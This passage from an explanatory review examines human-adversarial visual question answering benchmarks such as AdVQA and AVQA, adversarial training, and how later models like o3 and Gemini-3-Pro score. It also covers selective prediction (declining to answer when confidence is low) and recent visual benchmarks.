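Weak use of both modalities is the hardest of the six to judge. VisualBERT beats the question-only BERT by about 27 points on VQA v2 but by less than two on AdVQA. The small gap on AdVQA is weak evidence that the models barely use the image, because the collection method would produce a small gap even if they used it well. It excluded any question that the model in the loop answered correctly by using the image. The scores by type also show that the image helps VisualBERT and ViLBERT, by about five points or more on both "number" and "other" questions.

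Without the image, BERT guesses from the question alone. When a question mentions a sign or writing, it mostly answers "stop". For a city it answers "new york", for a brand "nike" or "coca-cola", and for what someone is holding "tennis racket". Models that did have the image made the same kind of guess when they answered "Sony" and "Samsung" to the question about the LG television. Weak multimodal understanding is therefore a plausible explanation, but the paper has no experiment that distinguishes it from an inability to read the logo.

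### Explanations that the paper rules out

Sheng and colleagues also list four unlikely explanations for the gap. The first is the limited answer vocabulary, which affects too few questions to account for a gap of more than 50 points.

The paper also sets aside language representation, or how well the models process a question's wording, as a cause of the failures, because BERT does about as well as the multimodal models. This is a weak argument. BERT gets its score largely by guessing common answers, which doesn't require understanding the question in detail. AdVQA's questions are longer and more specific than usual, so misunderstood wording could still be causing errors.

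The third possible explanation is a lack of pretraining. UniT, which Sheng and colleagues class as having only unimodal pretraining, did slightly better than the models with multimodal pretraining. But it beat ViLBERT by only 0.11 points, less than its own variation between seeds. UniT is also a poor example of a model without multimodal pretraining, because the researchers started from a version already trained on eight datasets, some of them for tasks that combine images and language. It is safer to conclude that the multimodal pretraining of the time, mostly on captions, gave no visible advantage on AdVQA.

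The last is a lack of adversarial training, which they reject because of VILLA's low score. Here the word "adversarial" causes confusion. Gan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning*, made VILLA by training UNITER to withstand small amounts of noise. The noise goes into the vectors that represent the image regions or the words of the question, and an algorithm looks for the most harmful noise within a set limit. For the image, the training tries to reduce

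max L(f(x_img + δ, x_txt), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ < ε

Here x_img and x_txt are the vectors for the image and the question, δ is the noise, ε is the limit on its size, f is the model, y is the right answer, and L measures how wrong the model's prediction is. A second term does the same for noise in the words, and a third keeps the predictions with and without noise close together. The right answer stays the same because the noise is too small to change the meaning.

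Gan and colleagues reported that training UNITER-Large to resist faint noise, which produced VILLA-Large, raised its score on VQA v2 from 74.02% to 74.87%. The training didn't help on AdVQA, where VILLA-Large scored 28.59% and UNITER-Large scored 29.66%. The smaller versions of the two models had almost identical scores. So resistance to faint noise doesn't protect a model against people asking different questions.

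VILLA wasn't trained on questions that people wrote to fool a model, though, so its score can't rule out a benefit from that kind of adversarial training. Fine-tuning on AdVQA's validation set raised scores by six to seven and a half points, which suggests that such training helps.

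## Do the findings hold for other images, for training and for later models?

All of AdVQA's photographs come from COCO, and its question writers tried to fool a single trained model. Li, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial VQA*, built a second human-adversarial dataset, AVQA, using images from outside COCO and three models in the loop. AVQA also includes a training set, which AdVQA lacks.

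### A second dataset with different images

In the first two rounds of collection, crowd workers wrote questions about images from the web. The third round added pictures posted on Reddit and frames from films. For each question, the system picked one of three pretrained models at random (LXMERT, UNITER-Base or UNITER-Large), so that workers would not exploit the quirks of just one. Workers had up to five tries, and a try succeeded only if the worker judged the model's answer "definitely wrong". Nine other people then answered the question and rated their own confidence. Li and colleagues dropped questions that got fewer than six confident answers and no agreement. After each round they retrained the models on the new questions, as Nie and colleagues had done for text.

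| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image sources | Web | Web | Web, Reddit, films |
| Questions submitted | 93,100 | 70,400 | 79,500 |
| Model wrong, according to the writer (%) | 48.9 | 56.1 | 50.7 |
| Verified error rate (%) | 35.2 | 49.0 | 34.4 |

AVQA's verified rate over all three rounds is 38.1%, close to AdVQA's 36.17%, but the two datasets used different checks. In AdVQA, two other people had to agree that the model was wrong, whereas AVQA's nine annotators only supplied their own answers.

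Retraining didn't make the models noticeably harder to fool. Li and colleagues suspect that the question writers learned the models' weaknesses faster than retraining removed them. The jump in round 2 is doubtful, however, because the paper gives 23,500 verified questions for that round in one place and 37,800 in another, and neither is 49.0% of 70,400.

The models scored even lower on AVQA than on AdVQA. "Ordinary training" in the table means VQA v2 and Visual Genome.

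| Model | VQA v2, test-dev, ordinary training (%) | AVQA, test, ordinary training (%) | AVQA, test, with AVQA's training set added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 67.60 | 19.71 | 22.78 |
| LXMERT | 72.31 | 19.31 | 24.13 |
| UNITER-Base | 72.70 | 18.81 | 24.10 |
| UNITER-Large | 73.82 | 20.55 | 24.78 |
| VILLA-Base | 73.37 | 19.68 | 26.08 |

BUTD, the 2017 challenge winner, has an older design and was not one of the models the workers were trying to fool, yet it scored about the same as those models. The images also seemed to help very little, as on AdVQA. When Li and colleagues blanked them out, UNITER-Base scored 17.82%, 17.03% and 21.32% on the three rounds, compared with 17.91%, 18.55% and 20.17% with the images intact.

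So the low scores on AdVQA were not specific to COCO or to MoViE+MCAN. The two groups of writers also asked similar kinds of questions without being told to. Li and colleagues sorted 900 of their questions by hand and found that 29.6% involved counting and 15.4% involved reading text. In AdVQA, "how many" questions alone make up about 28% of the validation set.

The agreement is less useful for judging how large the weakness is, because both test sets contain only questions that fooled a model during collection, and so understate what similar models can do. AVQA's images are also unfamiliar, as well as its questions, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. AdVQA isolates the effect of the questions better, since its photographs are of the kind the models trained on.

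AVQA's later rounds show the effect of this selection. After training on rounds 1 and 2, UNITER-Base improved from 18.55% to 23.86% on the round 2 test but fell from 20.17% to 18.73% on round 3. UNITER-Large and LXMERT also fell on round 3. These drops probably resulted from the round 3 writers choosing questions to fool models with that same training, rather than from any harm done by the training.

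### Does training on adversarial questions help elsewhere?

Adding AVQA's training set raised scores on AVQA by three to six points and left VQA v2 scores almost unchanged. Li and colleagues also tried UNITER-Base on six other robustness tests. It improved from 64.56% to 65.42% on reworded questions, and by 0.6 and 1.4 points on two tests of logical combinations. It gained 1.1 points on a test of whether models answer both a question and its simpler sub-questions correctly. Its rate of inconsistent answers fell from 39.97% to 38.40% on one test with edited images and barely changed on another.

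These gains are small. The comparison model had no extra data, so the same number of ordinary questions about the same images might have helped just as much.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran the missing comparison for questions about text. They randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions to fool the language model BERT, to fool another model, ELECTRA, or with no model present. All three groups worked from the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and workers wrote five questions for each passage they were given. Everyone received the same base pay of $0.75, and the two adversarial groups earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled the model. In all, 741 people wrote more than 150,000 questions.

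Kaushik and colleagues then made three training sets of equal size. If three of a passage's five questions had fooled BERT, the first set included those three, the second included any three of the five, and the third included three questions from the group that wrote without a model. Comparing the sets separates the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of keeping only the questions that succeeded.

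The table gives results for RoBERTa, which was not in the loop, after training on about 11,300 questions of each kind. Scores are the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer. Natural Questions is a dataset of real search queries.

| Training questions | Test: questions that fooled BERT | Test: questions written without a model | Test: Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written without a model | 42.9 | 74.4 | 51.0 |
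| Written to fool BERT, random selection | 48.0 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| Written to fool BERT, successes only | 49.2 | 67.9 | 41.4 |

Models trained on adversarial questions did better on adversarial questions, including those from other projects, than models trained on ordinary questions. On the three test sets that Bartolo and colleagues collected, training on questions that had fooled a model gave scores 6.2 to 9.3 points higher than training on ordinary questions. But on 12 datasets from other sources, the adversarially trained models usually did worse.

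Most of the harm on Natural Questions came from keeping only the questions that fooled BERT. With the failed attempts included, questions written to fool BERT were nearly as useful for training as ordinary ones (50.6% against 51.0%). Dropping the failed attempts lowered the score by another nine points. BERT and ELECTRA showed the same pattern when trained on these sets.

This study was of text, where the answer is a phrase copied from a short passage, so its figures don't transfer to VQA, but the distinction between attempts and successes probably does. AVQA's training set includes questions that the model answered correctly, and Li and colleagues mixed it with ordinary data, which may be why it didn't hurt performance. When they trained UNITER-Base on AVQA alone, it scored only 59.99% on VQA v2, although the different images and the smaller amount of data could also account for that. AdVQA's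 validation set contains only successes, so the gains that VisualBERT and ViLBERT made on AdVQA after training on it are no evidence that they became better at ordinary questions.

### Do the questions represent ordinary use?

AdVQA leaves out every question that the model in the loop answered correctly. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, oppose this way of building tests for language models. They agree that existing benchmarks are inadequate, but favor better ordinary test sets as the remedy. They say a benchmark should cover the full range of relevant abilities, have consistent labels, be large enough to separate models reliably, and discourage the use of systems with harmful biases.

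AdVQA easily meets the size requirement. Its test set has 36,807 questions, so the sampling error on a score near 30% is only about a quarter of a point. Its labels are less consistent, as the example of the room with six or seven people shows.

The main difficulty is that AdVQA has few questions testing what MoViE+MCAN did well. If that model had been excellent at naming colours, AdVQA would contain hardly any questions about colour, and a later model could confuse red with green with almost no effect on its score. The mix of question types may also be unrepresentative, since ordinary users may ask for numbers much less often than AdVQA's writers did.

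Sheng and colleagues' answer is to report VQA v2 scores alongside AdVQA scores. This deals with the colour example, because a model that confused red with green would do badly on VQA v2. But it doesn't settle how much weight each score should get, so a user still can't work out from the two scores how often a system will be wrong. VQA v2 is not a sample of ordinary use either, since paid workers wrote its questions too.

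### How later models score

In *SIEVES*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) tested three later systems on AdVQA, with and without a tool for zooming in on parts of the image. Pixel-Reasoner, a small open model, scored 54.5% without the tool and 58.1% with it. OpenAI's o3 rose from 68.0% to 72.4%, and Google's Gemini-3-Pro from 80.3% to 81.4%. The best model of 2021 had scored 36.57%, but for several reasons that figure is not directly comparable with the later ones.

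Rodriguez and Rohrbach score answers differently. They take the most common human answer as the only right one and give no partial credit. A model that counts seven people where most annotators counted six scores zero, whereas VQA accuracy would give it 90%. But they use a language model (Qwen3-8B) to check whether a differently worded answer means the same thing, so "tea kettle" could get full marks where the answer is "kettle". They also used the 10,000 validation questions, because the answers to the test questions are not public.

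On VizWiz, Rodriguez and Rohrbach count any response to a question whose answer is "unanswerable" as wrong, since the system ought to decline to answer. They followed their VizWiz set-up for AdVQA, and if that includes this rule, even a perfect model could not score 100%.

Another difference is that the 2021 models were trained on VQA v2 and chose from a fixed list of answers, while the later ones answer in free text and were not fine-tuned on it for this experiment. Some of the later models may have been trained on the test data, since AdVQA's validation questions and answers have been public for years and COCO photographs are widespread on the web. Rodriguez and Rohrbach checked for overlap with the data they used to train their own component, but the training data of o3 and Gemini-3-Pro cannot be checked this way.

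Finally, newer models resemble MoViE+MCAN less, so they are likely to repeat fewer of its mistakes.

These factors still can't easily explain a rise of about 45 points. The 2021 models had learned to answer in the annotators' own wording, so a more forgiving judge would have added little to their scores. Being a different model from MoViE+MCAN doesn't help much on open questions either. Most of the improvement is probably real, but its exact size is unknown. For the same reasons, Gemini-3-Pro's 81.4% can't be compared directly with the human score of 89.01%.

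### When should a model decline to answer?

A system that scores 81.4% is wrong on almost one question in five, and its users can't tell which one. In selective prediction, the system may decline to answer when its confidence is low. A separate component, the selector, gives each answer a confidence score, and the system responds only if the score reaches a threshold τ. Two quantities then matter:

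coverage C(τ) = questions answered / all questions

risk R(τ) = wrong answers given / questions answered

A higher threshold usually lowers both. Coverage at risk r is the largest coverage that any threshold allows while the risk stays at or below r. These are the results on AdVQA with the zoom tool and Rodriguez and Rohrbach's own selector, SIEVES:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Coverage at 5% risk (%) | Coverage at 10% risk (%) | Coverage at 15% risk (%) | Coverage at 20% risk (%) |
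|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Reasoner | 58.1 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| o3 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 8.2 | 18.5 | 43.6 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 81.4 | 6.1 | 33.3 | 78.9 | 100 |

If a user accepts at most one wrong answer in ten, Gemini-3-Pro can answer only about 3,330 of the 10,000 questions (33% coverage), though it gets about 8,140 right when it answers them all. A perfect selector could accept those 8,140 answers plus 904 wrong ones and stay within the 10% limit, raising coverage to about 90%. The gap arises because the system can't reliably separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

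Some of that may be due to the dataset. Where annotators disagreed, a model can give a reasonable answer confidently and still be marked wrong, and no selector could predict this. Such cases reduce coverage most at low risk levels, where a few of them use up all the allowed errors. Coverage also rises steeply above the 10% limit, more than doubling when the limit is relaxed to 15%.

SIEVES is a small model that uses the zoomed-in crops as evidence. It estimates whether the answer is correct, whether the crop contains the relevant part of the image, and whether the answer fits the crop, then combines these estimates with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. On AdVQA, its coverage for Gemini-3-Pro was barely higher than that of a selector that estimated only correctness (33.3% against 32.5%), but for o3 it more than doubled coverage, from 3.8% to 8.2%. The zoom tool made a larger difference for Gemini-3-Pro,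 raising the simpler selector's coverage from 15.0% to 32.5%, although it raised accuracy by only 1.1 points.

Coverage at risk is optimistic because it uses the best threshold found after the answers have been marked. A system in use needs a threshold in advance. Rodriguez and Rohrbach tested thresholds set on other data and concluded that these do not guarantee a particular error rate on new kinds of questions.

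Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023) had already used AdVQA for this purpose in *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*. They mixed AdVQA questions into VQA v2 in varying proportions to imitate a system that gets mostly familiar questions and sometimes an unfamiliar one. This partly answers the objection about representativeness, although the right proportion is unknown.

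Dancette and colleagues set a much stricter limit of 1% risk. When one question in ten was unfamiliar, models that relied on their own confidence could answer fewer than 5% of the questions. A trained selector raised this to 25.38%, compared with 32.92% on VQA v2 alone. To train it, they divided the training data into parts and had a model answer each part after learning from the others. The selector then learned from these results which unseen questions a model tends to get wrong.

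### Visual tests in late 2026

Both o3 and Gemini-3-Pro date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. When they had to get all four prompts in a related group right, their average fell to 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the benchmark.

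The gap is far wider on Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test of what people infer from a scene without effort. Scale AI released it with the company Elorian in October 2026. The best model at launch, GPT-6-Astra, scored 53.6%, compared with 93.1% for people. Gemini-4-Argon has since reached 55.4% on the Scale Labs leaderboard, but the difference between the two models is within the margin of error of about four points.

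These questions require more judgement than most of AdVQA's. In one example from Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), the image shows a long shelf of law journals and the question is whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6-Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that there was too little space.
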